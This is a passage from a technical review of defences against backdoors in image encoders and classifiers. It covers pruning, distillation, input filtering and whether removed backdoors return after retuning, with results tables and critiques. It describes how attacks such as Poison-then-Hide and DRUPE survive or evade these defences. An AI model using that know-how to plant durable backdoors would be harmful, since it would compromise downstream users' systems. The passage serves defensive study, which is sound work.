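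Jin and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each channel's output on clean data, then removed the 20% of channels with the lowest averages from each convolutional layer in the last two stages of ResNet-50. In one test they pruned the backdoored encoder before fine-tuning it on aerial scenes, and in another they pruned it afterwards.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Student without pruning | 92.87% ± 0.52 | 87.05% ± 1.67 |
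| Teacher pruned, then fine-tuned | 92.22% ± 0.24 | 60.46% ± 15.12 |
| Student pruned after fine-tuning | 61.69% ± 3.41 | 20.13% ± 13.93 |

Pruning the teacher first reduced accuracy by 0.65 points, which is within the variation between runs. It lowered the attack success rate by about 27 points, but the trigger still worked on most images. Pruning may help a little when added to full fine-tuning, but it does not remove the backdoor.

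Pruning the student reduced ASR much further, to 20%, but lowered accuracy by 31 points. That ASR is still about nine times the base rate for 45 classes, although part of it may not be due to the trigger. The pruned model misclassifies 38% of clean images and could be assigning many of them to the target class anyway, and Jin and colleagues don't report a flip rate for the pruned models. The defence effectiveness rating would be higher for pruning the student (68%) than for pruning the teacher (63%), although few people would want to use the less accurate classifier.

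The comparison is not quite fair to pruning the student, because Jin and colleagues recorded these figures, including the 61.69% accuracy, after the pruning step of fine-pruning but before any fine-tuning to repair the damage. Fine-tuning restores the accuracy but also strengthens the backdoor again (see the section on whether a removed backdoor comes back).

Removing 20% of the channels may have done so much harm because it affected many layers at once. The last two stages of a ResNet-50 have nearly 30 convolutional layers, and each receives input from others that have also lost channels, so the errors can build up. Liu and colleagues could safely remove over two-thirds of a layer's neurons, but they pruned only one layer.

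The way Jin and colleagues ranked the channels may also have made pruning less effective. If they measured the output of the convolution itself, as their description suggests, a channel with large negative values would count as active. In a simple ReLU network, the ReLU would then set those values to zero, so the channel would be idle in Liu and colleagues' sense. ResNet-50 also rescales and shifts the values before the ReLU, which makes the ranking even harder to interpret. A user who wanted to follow the 2018 method closely would measure activity after the ReLU.

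Even a perfect ranking might not have helped much. If the backdoor shares features with the user's task, its neurons are strongly active on clean images, so a user who prunes the least active neurons will keep them. The two tests fit this explanation but don't prove it, since Jin and colleagues did not report how strongly each channel responded to the trigger.

### Distillation from a fine-tuned copy

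In distillation, one network learns to reproduce what another computes. Researchers usually call the two networks "teacher" and "student", but those words already refer to the downloaded model and the classifier built from it. Here, "reference" means the network being imitated, and "repaired model" means the network that the user trains to imitate it.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a defence published in 2021, makes the reference from the suspect model itself. The user fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images, which should weaken the backdoor. The user then trains the original model on clean images, both to label them correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the fine-tuned copy:

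loss = classification loss + β × (difference in attention maps, summed over layers)

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. At each position, it adds up the responses of all the layer's channels:

A(position) = Σ |a_c(position)|^p

where a_c is the output of channel c, and a power p greater than 1 makes strong responses stand out. The number β sets how much the match matters compared with correct labels. The intention is to bring neurons that react to the trigger into line with neurons that respond to the real content of the image. Since the user has no triggered images, though, the two models' maps have to match only on clean ones, and any effect on the trigger is indirect.

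The result also depends on the quality of the reference. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) made references for NAD by fine-tuning backdoored self-supervised encoders on a little clean data. The fine-tuned encoders kept part of the backdoor. They also lost accuracy on later tasks because they overfitted the few clean images and forgot some of their more general features. A repaired model that imitates such a reference can acquire both faults.

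### MIMIC: copying into a network with random weights

Han and colleagues designed MIMIC to avoid inheriting the attacker's weights. The suspect encoder, including its backdoor, is the reference. The repaired model starts as a network of the same design with random weights, and the user trains it on clean images to minimise

loss = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2

The terms are:

- L0, the difference between the features that the two encoders give the same image, measured by cosine distance.
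- L1, a standard loss for training encoders without labels, which is low when two altered versions of one image have similar features and different images have different features.
- L2, the difference between the two encoders' attention maps, with more weight on some layers than on others.

The numbers λ1 and λ2 balance the terms. None of the three needs labels, which is useful for an encoder that has no classes.

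To choose the layer weights in L2, Han and colleagues estimate the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. A layer with high mutual information receives a large weight, on the theory that it contains more of the encoder's useful knowledge.

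Han and colleagues prove that a layer's mutual information with the final features never decreases from one layer to the next. This supports giving later layers more weight, but it doesn't locate a backdoor, because the result holds for any network in which each layer depends only on the one before it, and for both triggered and clean images.

The argument that mutual information can separate backdoored layers from clean ones rests on a measurement. On a poisoned encoder, the estimate rose with depth for clean images and stayed close to zero for triggered ones. However, a successful trigger gives all images nearly the same final features. That leaves almost no variation to predict from any layer, so the mutual information would be low wherever the backdoor was. Weighting layers by mutual information may still help in practice, but the measurement does not show that it works by identifying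 the layers free of the backdoor.

Another experiment shows that starting from random weights is not enough to remove the backdoor. A repaired model trained with only L0 and L1 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.04%. Although it inherited no weights from the suspect encoder, it acquired much of the backdoor by copying that encoder's features. Adding the attention loss and the layer weights lowered the ASR.

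### MIMIC's results and the clean data it needs

Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on small ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, two sets of photographs of everyday objects. They planted backdoors with BadEncoder and with BASSL, an attack that poisons the encoder's training images. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels. They built classifiers for three tasks on each encoder. Each defence could use 2,000 clean images. The table gives averages over the two encoders and their tasks, and includes MEDIC, an earlier method that also distils into a fresh network.

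| Defence | BadEncoder: clean accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | BASSL: clean accuracy | BASSL: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30% | 97.67% | 72.92% | 50.68% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17% | 17.54% | 70.37% | 16.94% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.64% | 20.99% | 70.44% | 20.48% |
| NAD | 71.48% | 18.69% | 70.78% | 17.31% |
| MEDIC | 65.79% | 13.95% | 66.28% | 10.57% |
| MIMIC | 76.77% | 8.14% | 74.46% | 9.84% |

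Fine-pruning left a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR) than fine-tuning alone, so pruning did not help remove either of these inherited backdoors, though it may have preserved a little accuracy. Neural attention distillation (NAD) had a slightly lower ASR and slightly higher accuracy than fine-pruning, but its ASR was also no lower than that of fine-tuning alone.

MIMIC had the lowest average ASR against both attacks. An ASR of 8% or 10% could mean that very little of the backdoor remained. Han and colleagues note that even classifiers without a backdoor assign roughly 10% to 20% of triggered images to the target class in some of these tests. Four of the six classifiers had ten classes and the other two had 43, so if each spread its answers evenly, they would choose the target class about 7.4% of the time on average.

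Against BadEncoder, MIMIC lowered the accuracy of four of the six classifiers by 2.0 to 3.8 points, although Han and colleagues say it caused no loss. The average rose because the two classifiers for house numbers gained 6.6 and 7.5 points, so a user with a different task might lose a few points.

MIMIC used clean images amounting to 4% of the encoder's pretraining data. In one test, accuracy rose and the attack success rate fell as this share increased from 1% to 5%. MIMIC still lowered the attack success rate when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned, so a user doesn't need a perfectly clean set.

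A few thousand images, though easy to collect, may not be enough to repair a larger encoder. The repaired model must relearn its features from random weights, with only the suspect encoder's outputs as guidance. This worked for a ResNet-18 and small photographs. For CLIP, 4% of the pretraining data would be 16 million images. The number of images needed may not grow in proportion to the pretraining data, but the results on small encoders give little reason to expect that 2,000 would be enough to rebuild CLIP.

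### Distillation against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues call their method MIMIC, but they changed the original's central idea. They trained the suspect model to imitate a separate reference, either a known clean encoder or a pruned one, whereas the original copies the suspect encoder into a network with random weights. Their suspect model seems to have started with its own weights, which makes the procedure closer to NAD than to the original MIMIC. They trained for ten passes through the data, with losses for matching features and attention maps.

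| Model under repair | Reference | ASR before repair | ASR immediately after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published encoder | Clean | 0.01% | 0.33% ± 0.28 |
| Published encoder | Pruned | 0.01% | 3.80% ± 2.37 |
| Fine-tuned student | Clean | 87.05% | 0.33% ± 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned student | Pruned | 87.05% | 2.89% ± 1.17 |

Jin and colleagues write that the treatment reduced ASR to below 4% in all the backdoored models. In the published encoders, the attacker had already hidden the backdoor and ASR was almost zero, so a figure below 4% isn't a reduction. Their accuracy on aerial scenes was also only about 2%, no better than guessing, so ASR is not very informative for them at this stage. Only the two results for fine-tuned students show a large immediate effect. The section on whether a removed backdoor comes back covers what happened when Jin and colleagues trained all four models further.

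Even for the students, the loss of accuracy is unknown, because Jin and colleagues report no accuracy for any model they treated this way. The low ASR is also a reason for concern. The student labelled only 0.33% of the triggered images as parking lots, the target class, although about 2.2% of them do show parking lots, so it can have recognised at most 15% of those. A student that had simply stopped responding to the trigger should have recognised most of them.

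One possible explanation is that the repair disrupted the whole classifier. A student's classification layer is fitted to the features its encoder produced during fine-tuning. If distillation pulls those features towards a general-purpose reference, the old classification layer may no longer fit them. Accuracy would then be poor on clean images too, and the near-zero ASR would reflect a damaged classifier more than a successful defence. We cannot tell from Jin and colleagues' figures whether this happened.

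Using a clean encoder as a reference for repair makes sense mainly when it is weaker than the suspect model, perhaps because it is older or was trained on less data. A user with an equally good clean encoder could fine-tune that instead. But the more closely the repaired model matches a weaker reference, the more of its advantage over that reference it loses.

A pruned reference is easier to obtain because the user can make one from the suspect model, but it may retain part of the backdoor. In Jin and colleagues' other test, students fine-tuned from a pruned teacher still had an attack success rate of about 60%, which suggests that pruning alone does not produce a clean reference.

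The original MIMIC needs no clean reference, and it might do better against Poison-then-Hide because the repaired encoder inherits none of the attacker's weights. Jin and colleagues did not test that version. The backdoor might still survive, since copying features alone transferred much of the BadEncoder backdoor.

### Moving towards a flatter minimum

Fisher-information purification, a method published in 2024, repairs a model by fine-tuning it towards a flatter minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The idea is that training on poisoned data tends to leave a network in a sharper minimum than clean training does. The method uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, to penalise sharp minima and changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. Neither the 2019 nor the 2026 evaluation tested the method,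 so neither shows whether it removes inherited backdoors. It could remove a latent backdoor only if the user unfroze the affected layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of those layers was already enough in the 2019 evaluation. Poison-then-Hide would be a more useful test, because its backdoor can survive full fine-tuning and so may not depend on a sharp minimum.

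## Altering or rejecting inputs when the model is in use

Retraining, pruning and distillation all change a model's weights. Someone who uses a classifier inside a sealed product, or through another company's server, cannot change the weights, but may still be able to alter every image or reject suspicious ones before they reach the classifier. Either defence leaves the backdoor in the model and affects ordinary images for as long as the classifier is in use.

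### Blurring

Yao and colleagues tested blurring on their 65-person face recogniser. They used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d from the centre has a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2s²)

where s controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The kernel size is the width of the square of pixels that the filter averages. A common 3 × 3 kernel gives the centre pixel a weight of 4/16, the four pixels beside it 2/16 each and the four corners 1/16 each. A single pixel of brightness 160 on a black background becomes a smudge with 40 in the middle, 20 at the sides and 10 at the corners, while a large area of even brightness does not change. Small kernels remove only the finest detail, and larger ones remove coarser shapes as well.

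Yao and colleagues expected this to work because randomly chosen triggers had an ASR below 20% on traffic signs. That low rate suggested that the backdoor depended on an exact pattern, so blurring the pattern should disable the backdoor.

The random triggers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Yao and colleagues attributed these triggers' low ASR to the difficulty of planting a backdoor with an arbitrary pattern, so it does not show how a planted backdoor responds to a slightly altered copy of its trigger. An attacker who holds a printed trigger up to a camera also needs it to work despite some blur from the lens.

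As the blurring kernel grew, the attack success rate (ASR) fell faster than accuracy. But by the time ASR was below 20%, the student model's accuracy had dropped from 91.8% without blurring to below 65%. Yao and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy was too great for practical use.

Accuracy falls partly because the trigger and the faces rely on detail of similar size. The square trigger covered 4% of the image, so each side was a fifth of the image's width, about 45 pixels in VGG-Face's 224-pixel images. A light blur leaves the broad light and dark areas of a square that size intact, and a blur strong enough to merge them also merges the eyes, nose and mouth. The attacker had also optimised the pattern to produce the target's features, so it probably activates some of the same edge and shape detectors that the network uses to tell people apart.

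The recogniser had also been trained on sharp photographs rather than blurred ones. Training the student on blurred photographs might recover some accuracy, but anyone with the access to the model needed to do this could retrain the backdoored layers instead.

### Adding noise

Random noise is another way to disturb an image. Jin and colleagues measured its effect on student models fine-tuned to classify UC Merced's aerial scenes. They were testing whether their attack, Poison-then-Hide, would survive degraded data, and did not present noise as a defence. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random values added to the pixels.

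| Noise level | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.50% ± 1.71 | 93.88% ± 1.19 |
| 0.02 | 88.62% ± 2.05 | 91.78% ± 1.43 |
| 0.05 | 84.16% ± 4.46 | 78.24% ± 5.40 |
| 0.10 | 74.13% ± 8.55 | 36.27% ± 20.45 |
| 0.20 | 50.80% ± 10.39 | 4.00% ± 2.31 |

UC Merced has 21 classes, so the base rate is about 4.8% if the classes are equal in size. At the highest noise level, the trigger therefore had no clear effect, but the student misclassified almost half of the clean images.

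A user without the trigger could not test whether noise stopped it from working, so they could only add noise up to the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. If that limit were five percentage points, they would have to keep the noise level just below 0.05, where the trigger still worked on more than three-quarters of the images.

It may seem odd that such a faint trigger survives at that level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, noise of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, while the trigger changes no pixel by more than 8. But noise pushes each pixel in a random direction, and the trigger pushes every pixel in a direction the attacker chose. Consider a simple detector that adds up all n values in an image, reversing the sign of those that the trigger lowers. If the trigger uses its full 8 steps everywhere, then

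contribution of the trigger = 8n

typical contribution of the noise = 13√n

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. The trigger adds 1.2 million to the detector's sum and the noise about 5,000, so the noise would barely change the result. A deep network also combines evidence from many pixels, though not as a simple sum. Noise may therefore stop the backdoor mainly by disrupting the network's features in general, which would also explain why accuracy falls along with ASR. Jin and colleagues similarly observe that ASR drops once performance on the ordinary task is badly damaged.

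The loss of accuracy was close to that from blurring in 2019. Linear interpolation between the last two rows of the table gives an accuracy of about 62% when ASR reaches 20%. At that ASR, both the face recogniser and the aerial-scene classifier had lost about 30% of their correct answers. The close match is partly luck, because the networks, triggers and disturbances were all different, but no setting in either experiment stopped most attacks without a large loss of accuracy.

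The noise figures may not carry over exactly to a deployed model. Jin and colleagues do not say whether the students also trained on noisy images. If the students did, a user who added noise only after training would probably lose more accuracy than the table shows.

### How DeDe rejects triggered images

A filter that rejected only triggered images would leave every other image untouched. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) describes a filter for self-supervised encoders that compares each image with a reconstruction made from its features. In the example of the company's face recogniser, the encoder gives Anna's features to a stranger who shows the coloured square. An image reconstructed from those features would look more like Anna, and the mismatch with the original would reveal the trigger.

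The user trains such a network, called a decoder, on unlabelled images and leaves the suspect encoder unchanged. Features alone do not contain enough information to redraw an image, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original, which supply colour and texture. The reconstruction error for an image x is

error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x), P(x))‖²

where E(x) is the encoder's features, P(x) is the encoded form of the visible patches and D is the decoder. Training minimises the average error while hiding about 90% of each image. When the filter is in use, it hides about 99%, so that the reconstruction depends mostly on the features. The filter flags an image if its error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

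DeDe requires no labels or knowledge of the trigger, and the training images can come from a public dataset. In one test, training the decoder on 50,000 images took about 70 minutes on a single graphics card. Unlike blurring and adding noise, DeDe requires access to the encoder's features, so it cannot protect someone whose supplier returns only a label.

### DeDe's results on earlier attacks

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe against five attacks on a set of images, half of which carried the trigger. AUC, in the last column, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a filter no better than chance and 1 for a perfect filter.

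| Attack | Trigger | ASR without a defence | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Patch | 99.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.981 |
| DRUPE | Patch | 96.3% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.997 |
| CLIP Backdoor | Patch | 98.4% | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| CTRL | Invisible | 63.8% | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.912 |
| BadCLIP | Invisible | 11.7% | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.925 |

The ASR column is for a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, as it would be when a user inherits a backdoor. The patch attacks worked almost every time, and DeDe detected them very well. Its success against DRUPE is notable because DRUPE makes the features of triggered images blend in with those of ordinary images to evade detectors such as DECREE. DeDe was less accurate on the invisible triggers. For CTRL, Hou and colleagues also had to adjust the decoder's training to suit the attack, and for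 BadCLIP the AUC fell to 0.798 when they trained the decoder on a different dataset.

With DeDe in place and every rejected image counted as a failed attack, ASR was below 5% for all the attacks except BadCLIP, where it was 30.5%. In these tests 1% of the user's own training images were poisoned, and DeDe filtered the training set as well as the test images, so the results do not isolate its effect on a finished classifier. ASSET, an earlier filter that needs a small set of images known to be clean, left ASR between 49% and 98% under the same conditions.

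A user should expect more false alarms than the table shows. For every attack, the percentages of triggered and clean images flagged add up to almost exactly 100%. This suggests that the threshold was fitted to the test set, which a user could not do without knowing which images were triggered. Triggered images are also much rarer in practice. When Hou and colleagues reduced their share to 1% of 10,000 images, DeDe flagged 92 of the 100 BadEncoder images and 8.3% of the clean ones, or about 820, so only about one flagged image in ten carried a trigger.

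The reported accuracy does not seem to include the cost of these false alarms. With BadEncoder, the classifier was 86.3% accurate without DeDe and 86.5% accurate with it. If DeDe rejected 6.9% of clean images regardless of whether the classifier was right about them, and each rejection counted as a mistake, accuracy would be about 80%. False alarms matter less when someone can check the rejected image, as a guard can with a visitor's face, than when there is no time to check, as when a car is reading a road sign.

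### DeDe against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues ran DeDe on students that had inherited their backdoor and were classifying aerial scenes from RESISC.

| | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before filtering | 87.05% | 53.42% |
| ASR after filtering | 17.68% | 6.97% |
| Clean images kept | 21.19% | 11.08% |
| ASR among the triggered images kept | 95.56% | 65.95% |

DeDe rejected 79% of clean images for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP, though it seems to have stopped most of the attacks if judged only by the ASR after filtering. If each rejected clean image counts as a mistake, the ResNet-50 student's accuracy is at most 21%.

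The figures also make it possible to estimate how many triggered images the filter kept. Assume that Jin and colleagues, like Hou and colleagues, calculated ASR after filtering over all triggered images and counted the rejected ones as failed attacks. Then

ASR after filtering = share of triggered images kept × ASR among those kept

With ResNet-50, the filter keeps about 18.5% of triggered images (17.68 / 95.56) and 21.2% of clean ones. With CLIP, it keeps 10.6% of triggered images (6.97 / 65.95) and 11.1% of clean ones. The figures for triggered images are estimates, because each divides one average over several runs by another, but they suggest that the filter hardly distinguishes between the two. Jin and colleagues also describe its AUC as near random.

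Rejecting images at random would have worked about as well as DeDe. If the ResNet-50 user had kept a random 21.19% of all images, ASR would have fallen to 0.2119 × 87.05%, or 18.4%, less than a percentage point above DeDe's result. For CLIP, random rejection would have given an ASR of 5.9%, slightly lower than DeDe's.

ResNet-50's ASR was higher among the images DeDe kept than before filtering, so DeDe was more likely to reject a triggered image if the attack had failed on it. On the same assumption, DeDe kept about 20% of the triggered images on which the attack had succeeded, almost the same rate as for clean images, and only 6% of those on which it had failed.

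The high rejection rate suggests that the threshold was too low for these models, possibly because DeDe sets it from training errors, when the decoder is given 10% of each image, but applies it to reconstructions made from about 1%. Fine-tuning may also have removed feature details that the decoder needed. Raising the threshold would keep more clean images, but with an AUC near 0.5, it would also let through triggered images at much the same rate.

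It is less clear why the errors were so similar. DeDe can detect a trigger only if the trigger gives an image features that do not match its content. If Jin and colleagues used features from the published encoder, where the backdoor was still hidden, there may have been little mismatch to find. If they used features from the fine-tuned student, the trigger may have shifted those features just enough to change the label without greatly changing the reconstruction. It is unclear from their description of the test which features the decoder received.

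A user needs only clean images to detect the excessive rejections before relying on a filter like this. Testing whether the filter catches triggered images is harder, because it requires a test model with a planted backdoor and a known trigger.

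## Checking whether a removed backdoor comes back

People often retrain a repaired classifier. Pruning reduced the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' student model to 62%, for instance, and a user would want to recover the lost accuracy. A company may also retrain its face recogniser whenever it hires someone. Retraining changes the weights, so a backdoor that had no effect straight after the repair may start working again.

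### Why a low ASR can be temporary

ASR depends only on which class gets the highest score. For a triggered image, define

margin = score of the target class − highest score of any other class

The attack succeeds when the margin is positive. Suppose a backdoored model has a margin of +8 on every triggered image. One repair lowers it to −0.5 and another to −8. Both repaired models have an ASR of zero, but a small change to the weights could make the first model's margin positive again.

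Training on clean data does little to prevent a removed backdoor from returning, because weights with a working backdoor can fit the clean data as well as weights without one. If a repair has moved the weights only just outside the region where the trigger works, further training on harmless images may move them back in.

### Retuning repaired models

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how much of a backdoor is left after a repair. They planted ordinary backdoors in image classifiers, repaired the classifiers, and then briefly trained them on a small set of images, a step they call "retuning". Nearly all of these images were clean, but a few carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean model learns very little from so few triggered images, so a sharp rise in ASR suggests that the repaired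 model had kept much of the backdoor.

Min and colleagues tested five repair methods. ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. FT-SAM and FST both fine-tune the model on clean images, and I-BAU trains it to resist altered images. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which they call exact purification. The table averages their results over four attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the average ASR was 99.1% and the average accuracy was 94.6%.

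| Model | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no repair | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |

ASR measured right after repair did not reliably predict which repairs would last. FST lowered ASR to the level of a clean model, but retuning raised it to 93.9%. Some repairs lasted, such as an ANP repair of one backdoor planted by poisoning 1% of the training images, where retuning raised ASR only from 0.29% to 0.82%.

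Retuning is harsher than anything an ordinary user would do because it trains the model on triggered images. It shows that these models could relearn the backdoor very quickly, but it doesn't show that clean training would bring the backdoor back. The models also kept their original classes, so the backdoors were not inherited through transfer learning.

An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's repaired model, so Min and colleagues also looked for small changes to triggered images that would make the trigger work again without changing the weights. These raised ASR by 66 points on average. To find them, they used a retuned copy of the repaired model, which an attacker without access to the weights would not have. When they reused the changes on models repaired by other methods, which is closer to a real attacker's position, the average ASR was 32.1%.

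### How close the repaired model stays to the backdoored one

To explain the results, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model, W₁, with those of the backdoored model it came from, W₀:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired model, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, ASR tended to exceed 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half.

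They conclude that most repairs stop too early. Training reaches weights at which the trigger no longer works, but these weights are still close to the backdoored model along the line between the two, so retuning can easily move them back. The evidence for this is only a correlation, because exact purification differs from the other methods both in where it ends up and in using the real trigger. A better test is to push a model further along the line and see whether the repair lasts longer.

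### Path-aware minimization

Min and colleagues' own repair method, path-aware minimization (PAM), does this. It uses clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. If W is the model's current weights, each training step has three parts:

1. Move a distance ρ from W towards the backdoored model: W̃ = W + ρ·(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at W̃.
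3. Use that gradient to update W.

The trigger works better at W̃ than at W, so the loss is larger at W̃. The method can therefore keep moving W away from the backdoored model after W has stopped responding to the trigger, when ordinary training would have little left to correct.

A larger ρ made the repair more durable. Against the Blended attack, ASR after retuning was 33.3% with ρ = 0.1, 2.7% with ρ = 0.5 and 0.3% with ρ = 0.9. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over the same range. This supports the explanation, at least for ordinary backdoors.

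The next table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on three datasets, over four attacks for CIFAR-10 and three for each of the others.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before repair | 94.6% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy after BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy after PAM | 92.7% | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| ASR after BTI-DBF and retuning | 92.1% | 58.6% | 61.2% |
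| ASR after PAM and retuning | 4.6% | 0.9% | 7.5% |

Min and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 2%, but it was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. BTI-DBF alone reduced accuracy nearly as much, so moving further from the backdoored model lowered it only slightly more. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues also used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. They suggest that defenders choose ρ so that accuracy on held-out clean images stays above a limit set in advance.

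PAM performed worse in a later test. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran it against ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.1%, and retuning raised average ASR from 12.9% to 45.2%. For BadNets, ASR after retuning was 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the 2024 paper. Both papers used the same dataset and network, so the difference probably comes from how each team configured the attack, the repair or the retuning.

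Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to its dependence on BTI-DBF, which has trouble reconstructing a trigger when the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task. PAM might therefore do poorly against Poison-then-Hide, whose backdoor seems to share features with the user's task. Jin and colleagues did not test PAM against it.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, BI-BAU, generates altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but that still resemble their true class. It then trains the model to label them correctly. After retuning, the repaired models' ASR rose from 3.9% to 12.5%, with an accuracy of 84.2%. Repairing models with the real triggers gave a similar result, with ASR rising from 0.4% to 10.0%.

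Even repairs made with the real trigger didn't always last. Against Refool, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection, retuning the repaired model raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 70.8%. The repair may have left part of the backdoor in place, or the model may have relearned it from the retuning images. Retuning a clean model on the same images would help distinguish these explanations.

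### Further fine-tuning on clean images

Jin and colleagues ran a test closer to what a user would do. They applied three repair methods to ResNet-50 models carrying their backdoor, then fine-tuned the models on clean aerial scenes, which did not contain the trigger. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Student, pruned | 20.13% ± 13.93 | 47.63% ± 8.74 |
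| Student, MIMIC with clean reference | 0.33% ± 0.12 | 6.70% ± 5.48 |
| Student, MIMIC with pruned reference | 2.89% ± 1.17 | 25.06% ± 17.53 |
| Published encoder, MIMIC with clean reference | 0.33% ± 0.28 | 19.93% ± 11.20 |
| Published encoder, MIMIC with pruned reference | 3.80% ± 2.37 | 47.49% ± 25.24 |
| MARTINI | 99.85% ± 0.12 | 81.50% ± 3.20 |

The pruned student is good evidence that harmless training can strengthen a backdoor again. Further fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 61.69% to 92.38%, so a user would have thought the repair was going well. But its ASR was 47.63%, which is too high to be explained by ordinary mistakes at that accuracy. The student misclassified only 7.6% of clean images, and about 2.2% of the images belong to the target class, so it could have put at most about 10% of clean images in that class. The trigger must account for most of the remaining ASR.

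Jin and colleagues blocked the output of the pruned channels with a fixed gate. If they left the gate in place during the further training, the remaining channels were enough to carry the backdoor. In that case, pruning would have weakened the backdoor by disrupting the whole network, and the further training would have repaired that disruption, restoring both the backdoor and the accuracy.

The results for students treated with MIMIC, which trains a model to imitate a reference, are less certain. With a clean reference, the interval for ASR after further fine-tuning is about 1% to 12%, which includes the base rate of 2.2%, so the backdoor may have come back slightly or not at all. ASR was below the base rate straight after this repair, so some of the rise could be the student relearning to recognise parking lots, the target class. With a pruned reference, the interval is about 8% to 43%,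 which suggests that part of the backdoor survived.

For the published encoders, the further fine-tuning was the first training that could activate the hidden backdoor, so a rise in ASR is not really a return. A better comparison is the 87.05% ASR of a student fine-tuned from an untreated encoder. MIMIC partly succeeded, lowering that to about 20% with a clean reference and 47% with a pruned one. Jin and colleagues changed the method, so these figures don't show how long repairs by Han and colleagues' original MIMIC would last.

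MARTINI, which trains the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger, never lowered ASR, so its 81.50% doesn't show the backdoor returning either. Clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced ASR by 18 points and raised accuracy from 61.97% to 91.83%.

CLIP-Inspector was the most successful repair in this evaluation, but Jin and colleagues report no results for it after further fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the repair lasts.

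They also state that they have not established how clean fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. What they do prove is a condition under which the trigger will work. Let d be the distance between the weights of the user's fine-tuned model and those of a student that the attacker simulated, and let C limit how quickly the scores for a triggered image can change as the weights change. The trigger works on that image if

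margin in the simulated student > √2 · C · d

If a repair leaves the weights near their old position, further training could bring them close enough to those of a simulated student for this condition to hold, which would fit Min and colleagues' explanation. But Jin and colleagues did not measure these distances for repaired models, and the trigger could still work when the condition fails.

### Testing a repair again

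An experimenter who has the trigger can check whether a repair lasts as follows:

1. Repair the model and measure its clean accuracy, ASR and flip rate.
2. Fine-tune it on clean data as a later user would, until accuracy stops improving. Use images that played no part in the repair.
3. Measure accuracy, ASR and flip rate again on the same test images.
4. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds.

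Two other models should go through the same further fine-tuning. One is the backdoored model without the repair, since clean training alone can weaken a backdoor. Without that comparison, for example, we cannot tell whether MARTINI contributed to the fall from 99.85% to 81.50%. The other is a student built from a clean teacher, which gives the base rate.

The number of seeds matters because results can vary widely between runs. If the interval of ±25.24 points for one MIMIC result comes from five runs, single runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 19 runs. The experimenter should also report each run separately, because a user deploys one model, not an average. If the backdoor does not return in any of five runs, the chance of its returning could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

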